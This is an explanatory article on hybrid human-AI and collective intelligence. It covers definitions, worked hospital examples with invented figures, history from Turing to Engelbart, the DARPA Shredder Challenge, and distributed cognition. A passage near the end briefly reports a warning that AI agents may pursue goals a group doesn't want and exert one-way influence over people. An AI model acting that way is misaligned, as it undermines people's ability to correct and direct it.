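# Hybrid human-machine and collective intelligence: how systems of people, machines and networks differ from a single intelligent machine

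## What are hybrid intelligence and collective intelligence?

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make judgments by combining its members' work. The volunteers who write Wikipedia are a standard example. Hybrid intelligence combines human and artificial capabilities to reach results that neither reaches alone. A doctor who reads a scan with a computer's advice may be an example, if the two together do better than either would alone. Both differ from the single-machine approach, which aims to build one artificial system that does intelligent work by itself.

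Psychologists, computer scientists, management scholars and network scientists study hybrid and collective intelligence, but they have not agreed on a vocabulary. Some of their disagreements are only about labels, while others affect which systems count as successful.

### Where the definitions differ

Malone and Bernstein, in *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, use "collective" broadly enough to include families, armies, countries and companies, because all of them at least sometimes act together in ways that seem intelligent. A description of the field in the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Publications* adds connected groups of people and computers that write software or predict elections. Woolley, writing for the OECD, uses the term more narrowly for a single measurable statistical factor that predicts how well a group performs across many different tasks, much as general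 intelligence does for one person. A crowd that guesses one election correctly has shown collective intelligence in the broad sense but very little in Woolley's, because it has succeeded at only one task.

*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for hybrid intelligence, and it sets three conditions. People and machines must do the task together, though their individual goals may differ. Their joint result must be better than any of them could have reached alone. And they must learn from one another, so that the system keeps improving. This third condition is easy to overlook and hard to meet. A hospital would fail it if it bought a scan-reading model, never updated it and never told its doctors which scans they had misread, however accurate the hospital's diagnoses were. The research centre behind Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence* adopted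 these conditions because other authors had used the term loosely.

In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) include in their definition the purpose of augmenting human intellect instead of replacing it, but they don't include mutual learning. A system that got better results by steadily reducing the doctors' role could therefore meet Dellermann and colleagues' definition but not theirs.

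Authors also disagree about how hybrid and collective intelligence relate. Dellermann and colleagues keep them separate because collective intelligence typically involves large groups of similar members, such as people in a crowd or fish in a school, while hybrid intelligence involves members of different kinds. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) treats hybrid intelligence as collective intelligence with members of mixed types. The second view is easier to work with because a group's members don't have to be alike. A panel of three doctors and two models, for example, is plainly a group.

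The rest of the vocabulary is easier to learn from an example. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chest scan shows a tumour. It could organise the reading in four ways. The accuracy figures below are invented.

### A model alone

In a small-scale example of the single-machine approach, a hospital gives a scan to a model and treats its answer as final. The model is the system's only member, so nothing passes between members. The hospital considers the system a success if the model is right often enough, which probably means at least as often as the doctors it replaces.

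People still play a part, because doctors labelled the scans the model learned from and engineers chose its settings. Dellermann and colleagues call this human intelligence in the loop of AI, which is one common meaning of "human in the loop". *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) goes further and argues that all AI systems are hybrid intelligence systems, so designers need to examine human factors at every stage of a system's life. The advice is sensible, but the definition is too broad to be very useful because it doesn't distinguish a model working alone from one working with a doctor.

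### A doctor with a model's advice

Here the doctor reads the scan, the model gives its own answer, perhaps with a confidence score, and the doctor decides. Advice goes only from the model to the doctor. Whether the combination succeeds depends on what it is compared with, and two terms distinguish the comparisons.

Augmentation means that the human-AI combination does better than the human alone (HAI > H). Synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone (HAI > max(H, AI)). This notation comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), where H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of the human, the AI and the combination.

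Suppose a doctor alone reads 80% of scans correctly, a model alone 90%, and the doctor with the model's advice 86%. This is augmentation, because the combination is more accurate than the doctor alone, but it is not synergy, because the model alone is more accurate still. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the advice adds six correct readings per hundred scans, but a hospital allowed to use the model alone would get four more by doing so. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, but point out that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems have synergy in mind.

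It helps to see how the pair could end up at 86. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the human's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right. The same sorting for a hundred scans, on the assumption that the doctor and the model make their mistakes independently, might look like this:

| Doctor's own reading | Model's reading | Scans | Correct final decisions |
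|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72 | 72 |
| wrong | right | 18 | 12 |
| right | wrong | 8 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **86** |

The doctor and the model agree on 74 scans, so the doctor has little reason to change her answer on those. The result depends on the 26 scans where they disagree. If she always accepted the model's answer, she would get 18 of these right and finish with 90 overall, the same as the model. Synergy requires at least 19 correct answers here. She gets 14 because she rejects the model's correct answer six times and gives up her own correct answer six times.

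Those last six show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Campagner and colleagues use the term only when a person who was right follows a machine that was wrong. They call it automation complacency when both were wrong from the start and the error goes uncorrected. In everyday usage, "automation bias" covers both cases.

The table also shows why correlated errors matter. These are mistakes that different members tend to make on the same cases, so pooling their answers does not cancel them. The doctor and the model share only two errors in the table. If the doctor had also misread all ten scans that the model got wrong, their separate accuracies would still be 80% and 90%, but she could never correct the model by keeping to her own reading. The pair could then get at most 90 scans right, unless she came to doubt an answer on which they agreed.

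Synergy has other names. Campagner and colleagues treat "complementarity" as the same thing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) uses the term "complementary team performance", and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a property that an interaction either has or lacks. "Negative synergy" is used in two senses. In their 2024 formulas, Vaccaro and colleagues reserve it for a combination that does worse than both the human and the AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone find augmentation without synergy on average, and they apply the phrase even to results that fall short of only the better of the two. The invented pair at 86% has negative synergy only in this looser sense.

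*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) objects to the whole method of comparing scores, pointing out that it presupposes a single-agent baseline and so leaves out tasks that no person or machine could attempt alone. A better score also can't show whether the gain came from adding two contributions together, substituting one for the other, or an interaction that produced something new. The paper would reserve the word "synergy" for the interaction. The objection is fair, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves note that their 2024 analysis excludes tasks that neither side can do alone. It matters less for reading scans, because the doctor and the model can each do the whole task.

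The hospital could also let the model handle the clear scans and pass the doubtful ones to the doctor. This is deferral, a rule under which a machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Campagner and colleagues call this a logic of delegation, because either the model or the doctor makes the final judgment on each scan, whereas a doctor who gets advice from the model has to combine its judgment with their own.

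Both versions have a human in the loop, meaning that a person supplies, checks or approves some of the system's decisions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the phrase has become too vague, since people apply it both to someone who labels training data and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They would limit it to cases where the process can't produce a decision without the person's contribution. The doctor with a model's advice meets this definition, but under deferral she meets it only for the scans that reach her.

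### A panel of doctors and models

Suppose three doctors and two AI models read the same scan. They form a mixed group, which has three or more members and includes both people and AI systems. Each member gives an answer, and the majority answer becomes the diagnosis. Combining separate judgments by a fixed rule, such as an average or a vote, is called aggregation. No single member decides the result, which also depends on whoever chose the rule. The natural test of success is whether the panel beats its best single member. Whether it can depends on how accurate the members are and how much their errors overlap.

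So far, each member has submitted an answer to be counted without seeing anyone else's. The hospital could instead seat the doctors around a table, put the models' answers on a screen and let everyone revise. The members would be the same, but the system would work quite differently. The main distinction in the study of collective intelligence is between groups that pool independent judgments and groups that let their members influence one another.

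Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, use "wisdom of crowds" for the statistical pooling of independent judgments with minimal interaction, and reserve "collective intelligence" for groups that collaborate, respond to one another and adapt. They acknowledge that the literature is inconsistent about where the boundary lies, and many authors use "collective intelligence" for both, as the broad definition allows.

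Voting independently keeps the members of a group from spreading mistakes, but also from spreading discoveries. Suppose both models miss a small tumour and all three doctors see it. If they vote independently, the panel gets the scan right, three to two. If the doctors see the models' answers first and one of them gives way, the panel gets it wrong by the same margin. Now suppose one model marks a faint spot that the doctors and the other model all missed. In an independent vote, the panel misses it, four to one. If the doctors can see the mark and look again, two of them may change their minds, and the panel then gets the scan right.

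When a group has several members, how they are arranged begins to matter as much as who they are. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the result depends on who takes part, the order of people and machines, which of them interact first, and how the group combines answers along the way. A doctor who writes down her reading before seeing the model's answer contributes an independent judgment. If she sees the answer first, it may be hard to tell afterwards how much of the reading was hers.

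Baum and Laux define "hybrid" more narrowly. They use "complementary intelligence" for cases where a person and a machine form separate judgments that are then coordinated. In breast screening, for example, software flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist reviews the image along with the patient's history. Hybrid intelligence requires that the person's judgment depend on the machine's representations, as when a surgeon operates with a digital image of the organs laid over the patient's body. By this standard, the panel that votes blind is not hybrid. Dellermann and colleagues would instead ask whether the panel outperforms its members and whether those members learn.

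The related term "human-AI team" describes more than a group that votes. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) quotes a definition in which people and AI systems act as team members and work interdependently towards a common goal. The paper then asks what it would mean to share a goal with an AI, a question that many papers on teaming do not address.

### A hospital network with connected monitors

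In the last arrangement the scan is one item among many. Bedside monitors send heart rate and oxygen readings to a shared system. A model compares them with the scan. An AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools, retrieves last year's images, requests a repeat scan and alerts a nurse. The nurse examines the patient and calls a specialist, whose instructions change what the monitors measure next. ("Agent" has a wider use as well: Hemmatian and colleagues, like many who study networks, apply it to any member of a system, human or artificial.)

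In a hybrid collective, many people and machines make decisions, and each decision changes what later members see. Hemmatian and colleagues describe such a system as nodes (its members) joined by links through which they interact. The pattern of links can make a member important for reasons that have little to do with skill. If every alert from six pieces of software goes through one nurse, the network depends on that nurse's attention, and more accurate software will not necessarily help. Cui and Yasseri divide the network into three layers: physical contact, the exchange of information, and the mental processes that no one can observe directly. A fault can occur in any layer. For example, a sensor may be loose, an alert may go to the wrong ward, or a specialist may misunderstand a correct alert.

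Accuracy on scans is now too narrow a measure of success, because the hospital also wants to know whether patients get the right treatment in time and whether staff can cope with the false alarms. The terms augmentation and synergy still apply, but the comparisons they depend on are harder to set up because no doctor or model alone does what the network does.

The human role also varies from one decision to the next. If a drug order waits for a doctor's signature, the doctor is in the loop. If the system calls the emergency team by itself unless a nurse cancels the call, Baum and Laux would say that the nurse is on the loop, because she can stop or redirect a process that runs without her. They compare her position to a switch, whereas the doctor's signature is a gate. A specialist who sets the alarm thresholds in advance, and revises them when too many alarms prove false, is on the loop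 in a looser sense, since she influences the kind of decision the system makes but takes no part in any particular one.

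## How did some research move from one thinking machine to combinations of people and machines?

Between 1950 and 1962, some researchers proposed building a machine that would think by itself, and others proposed building computers that people could think with. The second proposal came about ten years after the first but did not replace it, and one of the second proposal's main advocates expected machines to do most of the thinking eventually. Systems combining thousands of people became practical only with the web.

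### One machine that thinks

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

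In Turing's imitation game, people take part only as the machine's rivals and judges. The machine gains nothing by being better than a person, because obvious superiority would give it away. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. He called this a very strong objection to the game, but thought it would not matter if a machine could pass anyway.

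Turing expected a single machine to be enough because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, given the right program. Engineers would therefore not need a new machine for each task, and the main problem became programming. Turing guessed that the imitation game would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace could fill that storage in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion), if they never had to throw anything away.

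Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it. Rewards would make the preceding behaviour more likely, and punishments would make it less likely. Since rewards and punishments carry very little information, the teacher would also give orders in a symbolic language. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that fixes it. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a real success.

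Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was programming, not hardware capacity. Their seven topics ranged from networks of artificial neurons to the role of randomness in creative thinking, but none concerned how a person would work with the machine.

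### One person with a computer

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent the hours he counted as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their results to a common form, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

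Licklider's notes about himself are weak evidence, as he admitted, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. In the same passage he noticed that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they would take, and this may matter more. If other researchers do the same, a computer that did the clerical work would save them time and also change which questions they ask.

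Licklider proposed dividing the work between people and computers according to what each did well. People are flexible but slow, while the computers of the time were fast and accurate but could only follow their programs. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. The differences between people and machines, which handicap the machine in Turing's game, were Licklider's reason for combining them.

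Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He used the word to exclude two kinds of system that already existed. In the first, a person does all the thinking and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In the second, engineers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine can't. Licklider called the second kind "semi-automatic" and observed that the people in it were there more to help than to be helped. Many current human-in-the-loop systems would probably not meet his definition of symbiosis for the same reason.

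No symbiotic system existed in 1960. Large computers were too fast and too expensive to run at the pace of one person's thinking, and people had to work out their problems before a computer could help. Licklider illustrated the delay with a general who wants a computer's help in a battle. The general formulates his question one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time it prints twenty feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic for further simulation. Licklider wanted a computer that could help while a person was still working out the question. That required machines that many users could share at once, better memory, and programming languages closer to the way people speak.

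Licklider conceded a lot to AI, which histories that present him as its opponent leave out. He noted that a program for proving geometry theorems already worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He was also willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. By his count, that left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His argument was about what to build in the meantime, and it doesn't depend on machines having any permanent limit.

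Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set no such time limit. He aimed to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, and he counted faster solutions, better solutions and solutions to previously hopeless problems as gains. He thought that intelligence is seldom what limits people's effectiveness. People solve hard problems by breaking them into small steps, using four kinds of help: physical tools, language, methods of working, and training. Engelbart proposed to improve all four together, because a new tool is of little use to someone who keeps working in the old way.

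Engelbart's main illustration is an architect working at a screen about three feet wide. The architect enters the shape of a hillside and then the walls and floors of a building, and the computer redraws the scene after each change. When the architect checks for glare, the computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It can also trace the daily movements of everyone who will use the building and show where they will get in one another's way. The architect makes every design decision, and the computer shows the consequences quickly enough to affect the next one.

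Engelbart wanted to start with a system that would help computer programmers write better software, including software for the system's next version. The Dartmouth proposal's goals included a machine that would improve itself, whereas Engelbart wanted people and their tools to improve together. The Doug Engelbart Institute traces his work from an idea in 1951 to a public demonstration in 1968. People remember him mainly for inventions such as the computer mouse, but technology was not the main focus of his research, according to the institute's *Historic Firsts*.

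### Thousands of people on a network

Licklider and Engelbart mostly described one person at one machine, but both also described ways for people to share work or computers. In Engelbart's example, an architect could store the whole design on a tape so that a builder or client could explore it and add notes. Licklider imagined "thinking centers" that each combined a library with a shared computer. Communication lines would connect the centers to one another and to their users, who would share the cost.

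The web later did much of this for ordinary users. Someone could post a problem once and let anyone online work on it, without hiring them or knowing who they were. One result was human computation, in which a system gives people the steps of a task that software does badly and leaves the rest to software. A contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, shows how this can work and what can go wrong.

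DARPA announced the Shredder Challenge in October 2011. According to DARPA (2013), the agency shredded five handwritten documents into more than 10,000 pieces, posted images of the pieces online and offered up to $50,000 to whoever could reassemble them. Competitors could use any method. They had to answer questions about what the documents said, because intelligence analysts usually want the information rather than the paper. The puzzles got harder, from about 200 pieces to more than 6,000.

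Nearly 9,000 entrants registered for the DARPA Shredder Challenge, but fewer than 2% had any success. DARPA counted 125 teams that solved puzzles, while the magazine Communications of the ACM counted 69 that answered at least one question correctly. Only one team, from San Francisco, solved all five puzzles, and it won the full prize on 2 December after nearly 600 hours of work. Gianchandani (2011), in *33 Days Later, the DARPA Shredder Challenge is Solved*, describes the winners as three programmers, while Communications of the ACM describes an eight-person team.

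The winners' system went through the same cycle thousands of times:

1. Software compared the edges and markings of the pieces and picked out pairs that might fit. A puzzle of 6,000 pieces has about 18 million possible pairs, far too many for people to check.
2. The software sent its suggestions over the internet to team members.
3. A team member looked at the suggestions, chose one and put the piece in place. The programmers aimed for a response within about a tenth of a second, since the members would be doing this for hundreds of hours.
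4. Meanwhile, the programmers kept changing the software. They had a scoring system that told them whether each change helped, and team member Otávio Good recalled that the suggestions became ten times as efficient within a few hours.

This is close to Licklider's division of labour, except that he had expected computers to play a clearly secondary part in matching patterns and recognising what was relevant. By 2011 the software made the first selection and people judged what was left. People still caught things the software missed. For example, some shredders had torn the paper through its thickness, and the second-placed team's computer treated the torn edges as blank, though anyone looking could see the tear. A member of the same team noticed that the last puzzle contained far too many d's for ordinary English, and the message turned out to be Morse code spelled in "dits" and "dahs".

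Adding more people did not reliably help. A team from the University of California, San Diego, turned the puzzles into an online game open to the public. Some players who wanted the team to lose accused it of cheating and moved pieces to the wrong places. The team added security measures, but these slowed everyone down, and the team fell from third place to sixth.

DARPA concluded that combining people and machines could solve large problems that would be nearly impossible by any other means. *DARPA Unshredding Contest* (Schneier, 2011) quotes Dan Kaufman, a DARPA official, as saying that the most effective approaches combined computation and crowds with "some clever detective work". The contest gives DARPA's conclusion some support, because the largest puzzle had too many pairs for people to check, and the software could not finish the puzzles by itself. But the contest compared teams rather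 than methods, and the winners may also have had the best programmers. They were also lucky that the documents carried a faint pattern of yellow dots, which worked as a map of how the pieces fitted together. Some printers and copiers add these dots so that the authorities can trace forged money. Good thought his team would have won without the dots. The winners also tailored their software to each puzzle, so they did not produce a general method for reading shredded paper.

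### Did the field change direction?

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, gave these lines of work separate names in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. "Human-imitative AI" is the aim Turing and the Dartmouth group shared, and "intelligence augmentation" is Engelbart's. "Intelligent infrastructure" means networks of computers, data and physical devices that support the environments people live in, such as a hospital's connected monitors. The Computing Community Consortium (2018) summarised his complaint that the way the public talks about AI can blind people to the challenges and opportunities across all three.

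Jordan's later account, *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), describes attention moving away from the single thinking machine and then back to it. This doesn't fit a history in which researchers gave up on the thinking machine and turned to augmentation and then to networks. According to Jordan, the phrase "AI" caused excitement in the 1950s, but for decades most of the action in computer science was elsewhere, in networks, search engines, human-computer interaction and eventually machine learning. Then came large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of human writing and produce fluent text. They seemed like a single human-like being, and the phrase returned to prominence. Jordan gives no figures for money or researchers, so his account is better evidence of what people discussed than of how many changed what they worked on.

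Jordan also questions whether an LLM should count as a single intelligent machine, and thinks it is as reasonable to compare one to a culture as to a person. Anyone who uses an LLM is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing it was trained on, and where those people agreed, the model can turn their agreement into useful general ideas.

The comparison is a useful reminder that the builders of the most prominent single machines depended on many contributors, much as Turing's child machine depended on a teacher. But those contributions don't make an LLM a collective when someone uses it, because the contributors take no part in answering questions. They can't correct the model, respond to one another or notice that it has misunderstood them, as members of a working group can.

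Jordan's economic argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on which comparison one prefers. He thinks the systems now emerging resemble a market more than a chatbot or a personal secretary, since they connect many people and machines with different goals. People both supply data and use the results. With a search engine, users found information and website owners got visitors. An LLM gives the answer itself, so fewer users need to visit the site it came from, and the people who wrote the material lose much of their reason to let a company use it.

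He therefore wants designers to combine three ways of thinking. Computational thinking addresses problems such as how to store a hospital's records and retrieve them efficiently. Inferential thinking is needed to predict from those records how a new patient will respond to a treatment, and to estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Economic thinking deals with people who know something the designer doesn't and may have reasons to hide it. More data usually won't solve this last problem, because a larger sample reduces errors from seeing too few cases but doesn't give these people a reason to be honest.

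Jordan's main example is a buyer who tests products before selling them. The suppliers may know which of their products are poor, but they profit whenever a poor one passes by luck. The buyer can make them share the cost of testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier pays $1,000 to enter a product and receives $20,000 if it passes, and that a poor product passes 5% of the time. A poor product brings in 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 on average, which only covers the fee. A good product that passes 80% of the time brings in an average of $16,000, a profit of $15,000. If the buyer raised the payment to $40,000, a poor product would make an average profit of $1,000, and suppliers would have a reason to enter as many poor products as they could.

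In the first version, the payment divided by the fee is 20 if the product passes and 0 if it fails, so for a poor product it averages exactly 1. Statisticians call this ratio an e-value, a number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the product is poor. Jordan cites a 2024 proof by Bates and colleagues that, in testing problems of this kind, contracts remove the incentive to cheat if and only if the buyer can express every option in them as an e-value. The result covers suppliers who want money. Such contracts would not have stopped the saboteurs in the San Diego team's game, who had no fee to lose and apparently just wanted the team to fail.

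The evidence better fits two programmes continuing side by side than a move from one to the other. Licklider argued for combining people and machines while praising the progress of AI, and the shredder team relied on computer vision, which lets a machine do some of the visual work a person would otherwise do. The problems Jordan describes also remained when attention returned to single general systems, because people still supply the data for those systems, use the results and have interests of their own.

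## How does a combined system differ from a single intelligent machine?

A combined system of people and machines differs from a single intelligent machine mainly because its parts have knowledge and goals of their own. This matters more than the number of parts, since a computer contains billions of transistors but is not usually called a group. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, count a system as collectively intelligent only if its parts have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their surroundings and the intelligence of the whole depends on this.

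### Six differences

The table compares a model that reads scans by itself with the hospital network described earlier, which includes doctors, nurses, monitors and an AI agent.

| | Single machine | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge is | In the trained model and any files it can search | Spread across people, records and machines |
| Where goals come from | The developer and whoever runs the model | Every person, plus the developer of each machine |
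| How parts communicate | Through connections the designer fixed | Through talk, notes, alarms and screens, over links that come and go |
| How errors arise | From a flaw that every copy of the model repeats | From flawed members, and from messages that go missing or get counted twice |
| How it grows | More data, computing power or training | More members or better links, with more coordination to do |
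| How to correct or stop it | Retrain it or stop running it | Change a member, a link or a rule, and find someone to take over the work |

Copying an AI model also copies most of the knowledge stored in it, but a hospital ward's knowledge is harder to move because it is spread among the staff. One nurse may know that a patient's oxygen readings are always low, while only the pharmacist knows that two of the patient's drugs interact badly. The ward works well if its staff know whom to ask. When an experienced nurse leaves, they lose both what she knew and her knowledge of whom to ask about the rest.

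Goals are also harder to trace in a combined system. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, assume that AI agents are "designed systems" that do not choose their own highest goals. Such an agent may still work towards something the group doesn't want, such as profit for its developer. Gupta and colleagues expect agents to get better at influencing people and warn that this influence will be one-way unless people have clear ways to change the agents' goals.

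Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, borrow a distinction between solid and liquid brains to describe how parts communicate. In a solid brain, such as a network of neurons, the same parts stay connected for a long time. In a liquid brain, such as an ant colony, the parts move around and meet briefly. A trained neural network is solid, while a hospital is closer to liquid, because shifts change and a specialist may speak to a particular nurse only once. This makes mistakes in a hospital harder to investigate, since nobody can rerun a handover between shifts the way an engineer can usually run a model again on the same scan.

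A combined system can also go wrong when every member does its own part correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. One such mistake is to treat overlapping information as independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient has a 10% chance of an infection, or odds of 1 to 9. A blood test multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. An AI that has seen only the same test reports that the infection is now much more likely. If the doctor takes this for new evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, and believes the chance is 80%, even though she and the AI both read the test correctly.

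A group becomes harder to coordinate as it grows. Five members form 10 possible pairs, and fifty form 1,225. No group needs to use every link, but someone has to decide which ones to use. According to Hemmatian and colleagues' review, adding members helps up to a point, after which the work of coordination and weaker individual accountability can cancel the gain.

The operator of a single model can shut it down, but not the copies that other people hold. A hospital can switch off one faulty part and keep working, but only if someone can do that part's job. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that designers plan a return to human-only operation, with smooth handovers, and set thresholds in advance for when a person should override the machine. Such a plan depends on the staff's ability to work without the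 machine, which they may have had little chance to practise.

### Can the whole system think?

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave the best-known argument that when no member of a system does the whole of a task, the system itself literally does it. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described how a navigation team on a US Navy ship found its position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship took compass bearings of landmarks and reported them by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. A plotter drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship was roughly where the lines crossed. The plotter didn't need to see the landmarks, because the bearings came from the sailors, who didn't need to know how to plot a position.

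Hutchins made a similar observation about airliners in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). Before landing, the crew has to change the shape of the wings at certain speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. The pilots look up the speeds on a card and move small markers to the matching points around the airspeed dial. As the plane slows, they compare the needle with the markers, so they don't have to recall the numbers. Studying only the pilots' memories would not show how the cockpit gets the speeds right.

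The argument that such a system thinks has four premises:

1. Cognition is a process of taking in information, storing it, transforming it and using it to guide action.
2. Finding the ship's position is a process of this kind.
3. The steps run through several people, a log and a chart, and no one person carries out all of them.
4. A step counts as part of a cognitive process because of the job it does, wherever it happens.

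If all four are true, the cognitive process belongs to the team together with its instruments.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended it in *The Extended Mind* (1998) with a story about two people going to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They thought Otto's notebook qualifies, though not every notebook would, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and accepts what he reads there without question. They also suggested, less firmly, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past.

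Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that this confuses being connected to a thinker with being part of the thinking. They imagined someone asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and being told that it was coupled to a mathematician. They also gave reasons to treat Otto's notebook differently from Inga's memory. The marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts, they argued, don't depend on such agreements. Human memory also has peculiarities that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list.

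Clark answered that a single neuron doesn't think either, however it is connected. The claim was that a part can belong to a thinking system because of what it does there, not that a connection turns a pencil or a notebook into a thinker. This answers the objection about the pencil, but it doesn't settle whether human memory and a notebook are similar enough to count as the same kind of process. That depends on how finely one describes the job they do. At a coarse level both keep an address until someone needs it, but in detail they work very differently.

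People who design combined systems mostly don't need to settle whether a chart is part of anyone's mind, because a clearer chart improves navigation either way. They need Hutchins's more modest finding that the team's abilities differ from those of its members and depend on how the work passes between them.

Otto's case is also an imperfect analogy for AI advice. He trusts his notebook automatically, but a doctor who trusted a model in the same way would be showing automation bias. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the case for counting the model as part of her mind would be strongest once she had stopped checking it.

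### Memory, attention and reasoning

Gupta and colleagues turn the idea of distributed thinking into a list of functions a designer can check. They argue that any intelligent system, whether a brain, a computer or a group, has to remember, direct its attention and reason. A group does these things partly within its members and partly between them. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) takes this to mean that people and AI form one distributed cognitive system, in which the AI is more than a tool.

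The account is best developed for memory. The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied close couples and found that each partner remembers some things and relies on the other for the rest. Each needs to know which subjects the other knows about, but not the details. He called this a transactive memory system. People treat computers similarly. Research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that people who expected future access to online information remembered less of it and more about where to find it.

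An AI system could keep track of who knows what in a team, but this can backfire. In an earlier study by Gupta and Woolley, small teams performed worse when a digital dashboard displayed each member's knowledge and specialities, apparently because the members could have kept track of this themselves and would have learned more by doing so.

Attention limits a group because its members can together handle only so much information. Each member also needs some idea of how busy the others are. Groups that manage attention well often work in bursts, alternating between quiet periods of separate work and periods when everyone answers quickly. Gupta and colleagues found many tools for managing one person's attention but very few for managing a group's.

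Reasoning includes deciding what the group is trying to achieve and who may make that decision. Gonzalez and colleagues compare what people and AI bring to all three functions, and add a fourth heading for how the group organises itself:

| | AI's contribution | People's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stores a great deal and finds it quickly, but may present false or outdated information with confidence | Know things from experience that no one has written down, but overlook what their colleagues know |
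| Attention | Watches constantly without tiring, but struggles with problems nobody prepared it for | Notice odd signals that need context, but miss routine ones when tired |
| Reasoning | Applies rules consistently and flags contradictions, but can't take responsibility | Weigh competing values and can answer for the result, but are open to bias and pressure |
| Organisation | Follows set procedures at scale, but has little ability to change its own role | Improvise and reorganise, but vary in reliability |

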